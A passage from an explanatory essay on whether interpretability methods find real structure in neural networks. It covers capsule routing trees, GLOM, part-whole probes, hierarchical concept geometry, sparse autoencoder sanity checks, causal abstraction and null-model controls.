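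Mitterreiter and colleagues also trained networks in which all the routing weights were equal and fixed. On AffNIST, these did better than learned routing in all 21 designs listed, with the best reaching 92% compared with 88% for learned routing. Image-specific connections are therefore unnecessary for recognising digits. They do seem to help with photographs. On CIFAR10, the paper's table shows learned routing ahead in 19 of 21 designs and level in the other two, although the text says that equal weights did better. But in the CIFAR10 network that the researchers examined in detail, the middle connections again varied little.

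A fixed connection isn't always wrong, since a nose belongs to a face in every image. The researchers also read the tree directly from the routing weights without training a probe, so the directions of the vectors might still contain information about parts. But the result is a serious warning against inferring structure from design, because CapsNet performed well even though the component built to hold a tree did not hold one.

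### Simpler trees from capsules

Renzulli, Tartaglione and Grangetto (2022) made the opposite complaint in *REM*, that routing produces too many trees. They rounded the routing weights to a few levels and counted each distinct pattern as one tree. A CapsNet produced 8,147 different trees for 10,000 test digits, far too many to interpret.

The two findings are compatible. The original CapsNet connects 1,152 first-layer capsules directly to ten digit capsules, so a slight change in a few of the 1,152 weights counts as a new tree. Mitterreiter and colleagues instead measured how much individual weights varied and found the least variation between middle layers that the original CapsNet doesn't have.

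Renzulli and colleagues reduced the number of trees by *pruning*, which removes network weights that hardly affect the output. Removing about 86% of the weights left accuracy on digits at 99.56% and reduced the entropy of the trees for each digit from 9.53 to 4.16 bits, roughly equivalent to going from 740 equally common trees to 18. But this reduction in entropy almost disappeared when the network also had to reconstruct its input, as the original CapsNet does. On Tiny ImageNet, which has photographs in 200 classes, pruning lowered accuracy from 58.5% to 54.0%.

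Extracting fewer trees does not necessarily make them more accurate. After one pass through the training data, when routing had learned little, the entropy was only 1.83 bits because all the weights were still nearly equal. *Hierarchical Object-Centric Learning with Capsule Networks* (Renzulli, 2024) describes the aim of a later version simply as extracting fewer trees. Digits are also a poor test because each image contains only one object, so in a network with one routing step, the ideal tree just attaches every part to that digit.

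*Learning Compositional Structures for Deep Learning* (2020) instead reports a result about behaviour, that capsule networks were better at detecting changes in how parts were arranged when each capsule sent most of its weight to one parent. This suggests that sharper routing makes a network more sensitive to arrangement, but it doesn't show that the routing matches the object's real parts.

### Islands of matching vectors

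Hinton himself came to see a basic weakness in capsules. Each capsule is dedicated to one type of part, so a designer or a training process has to determine whether a car headlight and an eye are the same type. If they share a capsule, it can't predict whether the whole is a car or a face, but if they have separate capsules, the network can't exploit the similarity in how they relate to their wholes.

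His 2021 proposal, GLOM, gives every patch of the image a column of vectors, one for each level of the tree, and has no dedicated capsules. Patches that belong to the same object or part have the same vector at the corresponding level. In the table, each letter stands for one vector.

| Level | Nostril | Bridge of nose | Lips | Thumb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | A | A | A | A |
| Face or hand | B | B | B | C |
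| Nose, mouth or finger | D | D | E | F |

Each "island" of matching vectors is a node of the tree. The nose (D) lies within the face (B), which lies within the person (A). In GLOM, as in the structural probe, a tree is a pattern of similarity among vectors. GLOM forms the islands by repeatedly replacing each vector with a weighted average of its previous value, predictions from the levels below and above, and similar vectors at the same level in nearby columns.

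Hinton described an idea rather than a working system. Garau, Bisagno and colleagues (2022) built a version called Agglomerator in *Interpretable part-whole hierarchies and conceptual-semantic relationships in neural networks*, and reported that part-whole hierarchies emerged at different levels of its columns. Radwan and Shehata (2024) say in *FEDPARTWHOLE* that Agglomerator fails on natural images more complex than toy datasets. They trained their own version, CCNet, on three styles of image, such as photographs and cartoons, and tested it on a fourth. Its accuracy averaged 75.7% across the four styles, compared with 34.8% for Agglomerator and 55.0% for a conventional network.

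Radwan and Shehata also show islands that match objects and their parts, but these are not evidence that CCNet forms trees. The published islands show CCNet's starting vectors, before it has updated them. Those vectors come from Segment Anything, a separate model that had already divided the image into objects, parts and subparts.

In *Modern GLOM* (October 2026), Modi and Rawat still described an implementation of GLOM as elusive. They proposed encoding the relationship between a part and its whole in the angle between their vectors, but left the quantitative results to a later paper.

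### Comparing the parts with human annotations

In *Object-Centric Learning for Part-Whole Hierarchies*, Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues (2026) compared two models that find objects and parts in opposite orders, a comparison that was not possible in the digit experiments. Each model divides the patches of an image among a small set of vectors called *slots*. One finds seven objects first and then divides each into four parts. The other finds 32 parts first and groups them into seven objects. Both learned to reconstruct the activations of DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels.

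The researchers compared the results with human annotations of objects and parts in 2,183 photographs. A part counted as found if the model's region overlapped the annotated one enough. Overlap is the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover. A part's parent could be checked only if the model had also found the object. All values except overlap are percentages.

| Model | Required overlap | Parts found | Parts with a checkable parent | Parent correct |
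|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects first | 0.5 | 2.2 | 0.7 | 96.2 |
| Parts first | 0.5 | 1.7 | 0.6 | 97.7 |
| Objects first | 0.25 | 10.4 | 5.6 | 91.6 |
| Parts first | 0.25 | 10.3 | 5.7 | 91.9 |

The high figures for correct parents cover fewer than 1% of the annotated parts at the stricter threshold. In the objects-first model, they are also largely due to the design, since the model searches for each part inside its parent's region.

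These models were still useful. When a language model used the slots to answer questions about images, the objects-first model reached 48.4%, compared with 47.5% for seven slots without a hierarchy. But 35 slots without a hierarchy reached 48.1%, and the original DINOv2 activations, without any grouping, reached 49.3%. A small gain in performance is therefore poor evidence that the model has found the right parts.

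Some of the missed parts may be too small for DINOv2's grid of 16 by 16 patches. Annotators can also divide an object in different ways, just as linguists have rival schemes for annotating sentences. A chair can be one object, or a back, a seat and four legs, or many smaller surfaces, and learning to reconstruct activations doesn't favour the division the annotators chose.

### A structural probe for images

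In *Finding Structural Knowledge in Multimodal-BERT*, Milewski, de Lhoneux and Moens (2022) applied Hewitt and Manning's probes to UNITER and ViLBERT, two transformers that process an image together with its caption. An object detector first divides the image into regions. Milewski et al. probed the activations of these regions for a tree connecting the regions.

They derived this *scene tree* from the caption, using about 30,000 photographs in which annotators had linked phrases to regions. The whole image is the root, and each region's parent is the region of the nearest phrase above it in the caption's dependency tree. For "A man on a horse waves", the horse's parent is the man, and the man's parent is the whole image. This isn't a part-whole tree, since a horse is not part of its rider. A differently worded caption could also give a different tree for the same photograph.

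The distance probe did much worse on the transformers' activations than on the object detector's original output, and its scores tended to fall from layer to layer. So the first of the four claims fails for scene-tree distances in these models. Depth scores were slightly above the baselines but fluctuated between layers. Milewski and colleagues conclude that the models do not encode scene trees. This is little evidence of whether the models represent parts and wholes, because testing that would require a tree drawn from the image itself.

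### Vision transformers

The evidence on current vision transformers is thin. Modi and Rawat mention earlier work that found islands of matching vectors in a transformer trained only to recognise videos. They also say they had assumed that a transformer's layers naturally encode part-whole hierarchies, and that this proved wrong. These findings can both be true, because islands at a single level show that the network groups patches but not that it nests one group inside another.

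Recent probing work has mostly studied properties other than part-whole structure. *From Edges to Depth* (2026) examines a spatial hierarchy of scene features rather than of objects and their parts. *Understanding Geometric Representations in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers via Subspace Intervention* (2026) combines probes with interventions to study geometry. Its linear probe on single patches scored 0.916 for DINOv2 and 0.603 for MAE, a network that learns by filling in hidden patches. A decoder that combines information from the whole image scored 0.948 and 0.702, so the choice of probe matters much more for MAE than for DINOv2.

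No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have changed a part-whole tree inside a vision transformer and measured the effect on the model's output. A test could use a photo of a mug in front of a jug, with a handle that might belong to either. A researcher would alter the activations until a probe's output showed the handle as part of the jug, then check whether the model's answer to "Which one has a handle?" changed while its answers about the handle's colour and position stayed the same.

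## Do the same errors arise with other interpretability methods?

Like probes, other interpretability methods can find structure where a network has none. Researchers have made similar claims about hierarchies of concepts, the simple features that make up an activation, and the algorithms that networks carry out. In each case, later experiments applied the same method where the structure could not exist and often got similar results.

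### Animals, mammals and dogs

In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) asked how language models store hierarchies, such as a dog being a mammal and a mammal being an animal. They examined only the model's last step, where it scores each word in its vocabulary as a possible next word by taking the dot product of that word's *output vector* with the final activation.

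Park and colleagues define the vector for "animal" by its effect. Adding it to the final activation should make animal words more probable without favouring mammals over birds. Every animal word must then have the same dot product with it. They proved that, under this definition, the vector for "animal" is perpendicular to the step from "animal" to "mammal". For example:

- animal (1, 0, 0)
- mammal (1, 1, 0)
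- bird (1, 0, 1)

The step from "animal" to "mammal" is (0, 1, 0). Its dot product with the vector for "animal", (1, 0, 0), is 0, so the two are perpendicular. The difference between "mammal" and "bird" is also perpendicular to "animal". This resembles the ideal arrangement for syntax trees, in which each edge is a step in a new direction.

To test the prediction, the researchers used 593 noun categories from WordNet and the output vectors of Gemma-2B. They first *whitened* the vectors, rescaling them to vary equally in all directions. They then estimated a vector for each category from its words and calculated the cosine between each parent's vector and the vector from that parent to its child. The cosines were close to 0, which means the vectors were nearly perpendicular.

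They also calculated how adding the vector for one contrast would change the scores of pairs of words. The table gives average changes.

| Contrast added | Change for that contrast | Change for a contrast lower in the hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| Plant to animal | 5.13 | −0.06 (mammal to reptile) |
| Fluid to solid | 9.83 | 0.38 (crystal to food) |
| Scientist to contestant | 14.42 | −0.15 (athlete to player) |

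The averages in the last column are small, but the standard deviations across pairs are between 1.1 and 1.5. The changes depend only on the output vectors, not on the text the model is reading. They show how the last step would respond to an edit, but not how the model computes that a dog is an animal.

### What random vectors do

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues object in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that these results are trivially true in high-dimensional spaces. An earlier post, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, had applied the method to made-up categories of unrelated words, such as "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine". These categories appeared perpendicular in the same way, and so did joy and sadness, which one might expect to point in opposite directions.

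Random vectors in a high-dimensional space are usually nearly perpendicular. Given two random vectors of length 1 in n dimensions, we can rotate the axes so that the first is (1, 0, …, 0). The cosine between them is then the first entry of the second vector. The squares of that vector's n entries add up to 1, and all the entries have the same distribution, so each square averages 1/n. The cosine averages 0 by symmetry, so its standard deviation is 1/√n. Gemma-2B's vectors have 2,048 entries, which gives a standard deviation of 0.022, so about 95% of random pairs are within 2.5 degrees of a right angle.

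This makes some of the predictions very weak. If the vectors for "animal", "mammal" and "bird" were random, "animal" would still be almost perpendicular to the difference between the other two. But random vectors would not satisfy the prediction that a parent is perpendicular to the difference between its child and itself. If the parent p and the child c are perpendicular vectors of length 1, then (c − p) · p = 0 − 1 = −1 and c − p has length √2, so the cosine between c − p and p is about −0.71.

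Another reason the nonsense categories can pass this test is that the parent category contains all the child's words. Suppose four unrelated words have the vectors (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0) and so on, and each category's vector is the average of its words' vectors. The parent, with all four words, is (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼), and a child with the first two is (½, ½, 0, 0). The step from parent to child is (¼, ¼, −¼, −¼), which is perpendicular to the parent even though the categories mean nothing.

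In a reply, Park agreed that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines and pointed to new ones in a revised version of the paper. One replaces the parent with a random category. Another shuffles the output vectors among the words, which removes the vectors' meaning but keeps the category lists. The researchers also estimated each category's vector from a separate random 70% of its words, so that the parent's sample no longer contained all of the child's.

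| Output vectors | Words used | Cosine between parent and step to child |
|---|---|---|
| Real | All | Near 0 |
| Real, with a random parent | All | Far from 0 |
| Shuffled | All | Near 0 |
| Real | Separate 70% samples | Near 0 |
| Shuffled | Separate 70% samples | Around −0.2 |

The third row confirms that overlapping lists are enough to produce the original result. The last two rows show that some effect remains once the overlap is broken, and that it depends on the words' meanings. Park also recalculated the emotion example. The critics' plot had compared sadness with all emotions, without estimating a vector for joy. When Park estimated vectors for both sadness and joy, the cosine between "sadness" and the difference between "sadness" and "joy" was 0.68, so the two are not perpendicular.

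The critics were therefore right about the evidence in the original paper, but the stronger claim that the geometry is trivial does not hold for parents and children. It does hold for a separate finding, that categories such as mammals, birds and fish form the corners of a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent. Golechha and colleagues found the same for random categories, as expected, because any three points not on a line form a triangle.

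Even genuine geometry can have a simple source. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) traces the hierarchical geometry of concepts to how often words appear near one another in text. In both word2vec and language models, the directions of greatest variation separate broad branches of WordNet, and directions with less variation separate finer ones. The paper concludes that this geometry is real but need not come from exactly perpendicular concepts. A model could therefore have it without any procedure for reasoning about categories, much as a probe can connect "dog" to "barks" without using syntax.

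Testing for such a procedure requires checking whether an edit has the expected effects elsewhere in the hierarchy. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), which extends the search to earlier layers and to multi-word names such as "Babe Ruth", distinguishes this test from merely recovering or steering a concept's parent. For instance, if an edit made a model classify an unfamiliar animal as a bird instead of a mammal, the model should also predict that it has feathers and still classify it as an animal.

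### Sparse autoencoders

A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that approximates each activation x as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

The directions dⱼ are the same for every activation, but the strengths zⱼ vary. For any given activation, nearly all the strengths are zero. Training reduces the difference between the two sides while keeping few strengths non-zero. There can be many more directions than the activation has dimensions, which leaves room for many concepts that rarely occur together. Researchers hope that each direction, or *feature*, corresponds to a concept the network uses.

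Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder needs no labels, so researchers must work out afterwards what each feature means. They usually give another language model examples of text where the feature is active and ask it to describe the pattern. The model then sees other examples with some words marked, and uses the description to judge which of the marked words activate the feature. If it does this well, the feature counts as interpretable.

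In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this test to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and to copies with random weights. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The scores differed more in the smallest models.

In a further control that helps explain this, the researchers replaced each word's vector with fresh noise every time the word appeared, and the scores fell close to chance. Random weights, by contrast, turn the same word into similar activations each time, so an autoencoder can find a feature that is active on "dog" and almost nothing else. Such a feature is easy to describe even though the network has not learned anything about dogs.

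Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity spread across different words. In the trained models, the spread increased in later layers, as it would if the features became more abstract. In the random models, most features stayed tied to one or a few words. Training had changed the features in a way the interpretability scores did not detect.

The result undermines the claim that a high average score means an autoencoder has found learned concepts. It does not show that sparse autoencoders find nothing in trained models, a reading that Heap and colleagues explicitly reject. They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder, and similar averages reveal little about any single feature. A researcher who shows that a particular feature responds to many paraphrases of an idea, and that changing the feature alters the output accordingly, has evidence that a random network could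 not match.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether the autoencoder's training matters, rather than the model's training, which the random networks test. They kept the trained language model, chiefly Gemma-2-2B, and held part of the autoencoder at or near random values. One version had random directions, another had a random rule for when each feature is active, and a third could adjust its directions, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The table shows the reported scores for these baselines and for fully trained autoencoders.

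| Measure | Baselines | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation in the activations explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Predicting concepts from single features or a few | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing facts without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Because the gaps are small, good scores on these measures don't show that an autoencoder has found the model's own features. The third version is only partly random, though. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 to some useful direction, whereas the cosine between two random directions would rarely exceed 0.05. This version performed best on the first two measures, so some of its success may come from what it learned.

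An experiment on artificial data avoids that ambiguity because the correct answer is known. Korznikov and colleagues built activations with 100 entries from 3,200 random directions, with about 20 active at a time. One popular type of autoencoder explained about 67% of the variation but closely matched only three of the 3,200 directions. Another type, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the directions. When some directions were much more common than others, as is realistic, TopK recovered 43% and three other types recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common. An autoencoder can reconstruct activations well from the wrong parts, just as a spanning tree can score well on short edges while missing the long ones.

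### Causal abstraction

*Causal abstraction* starts with an algorithm that could solve a task and tests whether a network implements it. Suppose a network receives four letters and must output "yes" if the first two match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches, and "no" otherwise. One algorithm computes P (whether the first two match) and Q (whether the last two match), then outputs "yes" if P and Q are equal.

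To test the algorithm, a researcher proposes which part of an activation holds P. On AABB, P and Q are both true, so the answer is "yes". On ACBB, P is false. If the network implements the algorithm, copying that part from the ACBB run into the AABB run should change the answer to "no". *Interchange-intervention accuracy* is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the predicted answer.

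P is unlikely to occupy a separate set of entries in an activation, so researchers use an *alignment map* φ to convert the activation into new coordinates, some of which stand for P and others for Q. After the swap, the inverse map turns the result back into an activation. In distributed alignment search, the method Boguraev and colleagues used for fillers and gaps, φ is linear.

The definition of causal abstraction does not require a linear map. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that unrestricted maps can align any network with any algorithm under fairly weak conditions. The main conditions are that different inputs produce different activations and that the later layers can produce every possible output when given the right activations.

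Under these conditions, a swap can produce the predicted answer even if the network doesn't compute P anywhere. The map can identify the input from the activation, calculate P and Q itself, and write them into separate coordinates. After the swap, the inverse map only has to return some activation from which the later layers give that answer.

Sutter and colleagues tested flexible non-linear maps on the task of completing "John gave a bottle of milk to" with the right name. They reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy on randomly initialised language models. They could also align the algorithm with the smallest trained Pythia models, which cannot do the task. In smaller networks on an equality task like the one above, linear maps worked better in the first layer, but this difference disappeared with more powerful maps.

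This is the same problem as the over-strong probe, with an intervention added. Pimentel, who co-wrote the paper, had argued in 2020 that every network encodes syntax, and both arguments rely on activations that preserve the input. A probe only has to read the property, whereas an alignment map also has to write activations that produce the right output, which the condition on the later layers makes possible. So if a researcher trained a flexible map to make an intervention change the output as predicted, that change alone is not convincing evidence. Tucker and colleagues' tree edits are less exposed to this problem because they trained their probes on trees, not on the model's answers.

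Most published work uses linear maps, and Sutter and colleagues say that the problem does not arise under that restriction, so their result does not refute that work. However, a linear map can miss information that the network stores non-linearly, and they see no principled way to decide how flexible the map should be. One of their findings suggests a partial answer. As training progressed, simpler maps were enough for perfect accuracy, so the complexity of the map that an alignment needs could serve as evidence, as description length does for probes.

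Another safeguard is to check, before any swap, that the network and the algorithm give the same answers. The paper's formal definition requires this check, and a network that cannot do the task fails it. But when two algorithms both give the right answers, the check does not help researchers tell which one the network uses, which is usually what they want to know.

### Explanations as statistical hypotheses

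In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found "brain activity" that predicted the emotions in the pictures. They had made many comparisons without correcting for the number that would look significant by chance. With 200 comparisons and the usual 5% threshold, about ten will look significant even if there is no real effect.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reproduces the effect with a randomly initialised BERT. Several directions in the network's activations correlated with whether film reviews were positive, and a probe predicted the reviews' sentiment better than chance. Correcting for multiple comparisons deals with weak correlations like these, but it does not help when a result is well above chance and still no better than a random network would give, which is a common problem with probes.

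The paper proposes treating an explanation as a statistical hypothesis about a network. Researchers should state which questions the explanation is meant to answer, what kinds of explanation they allow and how they measure its errors. They should then report the uncertainty and compare the result with a *null model*, a system without the proposed mechanism.

The untrained networks that Zhang and Bowman compared with trained ones are one kind of null model. Testing many untrained copies, each with different random weights, shows how often a given score would occur without any training. Other null models include networks with one block of layers randomised, which show whether the result depends on what that block learned, and partly trained networks, which show when the result appears during training.

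The paper calls passing a null-model test a low bar. Such a test can rule out an explanation that fits a random network as well as the trained one, as with Sutter and colleagues' untrained models. But several incompatible explanations may fit a trained network equally well and all beat the null model, which the paper considers the deeper problem. It recommends limiting the kinds of explanation allowed when observations leave too many possibilities open, and using more targeted interventions when a network has several mechanisms that could each produce the same behaviour. Redundant copies of a tree would be such mechanisms.

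The paper also warns against treating a concept's linear decodability as evidence that the network computes it. Comparing the network with a randomised one does not always reveal this mistake, because training can make a property easier to decode even if the network doesn't use it.

### Detecting a property and explaining a model

Whether that matters depends on the purpose. Suppose a company wants to flag conversations in which users ask for medical advice. A probe on a model's activations is suitable if it makes few errors in practice, including on conversations worded in unusual ways. The model doesn't have to use the direction that the probe reads, and the probe can do part of the computation itself, because the company wants to know about the conversation, not the model.

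The presence of information in a model's activations is enough for detection, but if the company wants to explain why the model gave dangerous advice, or edit the model to prevent it, it needs evidence that the model uses that information. Barez and colleagues describe the probing studies of 2016 to 2019 as a rich catalogue of information present in activations, and say researchers must still consider carefully what conclusions its presence supports.

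Successful editing does not guarantee a correct explanation. Korznikov and colleagues' baselines edited facts about as well as fully trained autoencoders, and an edit can work through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. Someone who only wants to change the model's answers can still accept such an edit after checking its effects on new inputs, including unwanted ones, but the edit isn't enough to show how the model normally produces those answers.

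Whether a model uses the signal that a probe reads can also matter for detection when the property being detected belongs to the model, as in Joshi and colleagues' example of refusal. If the model does not use the signal, further training could change when it refuses without changing the signal. The probe would then keep predicting the old behaviour, so its operators would have to retest it after every update.
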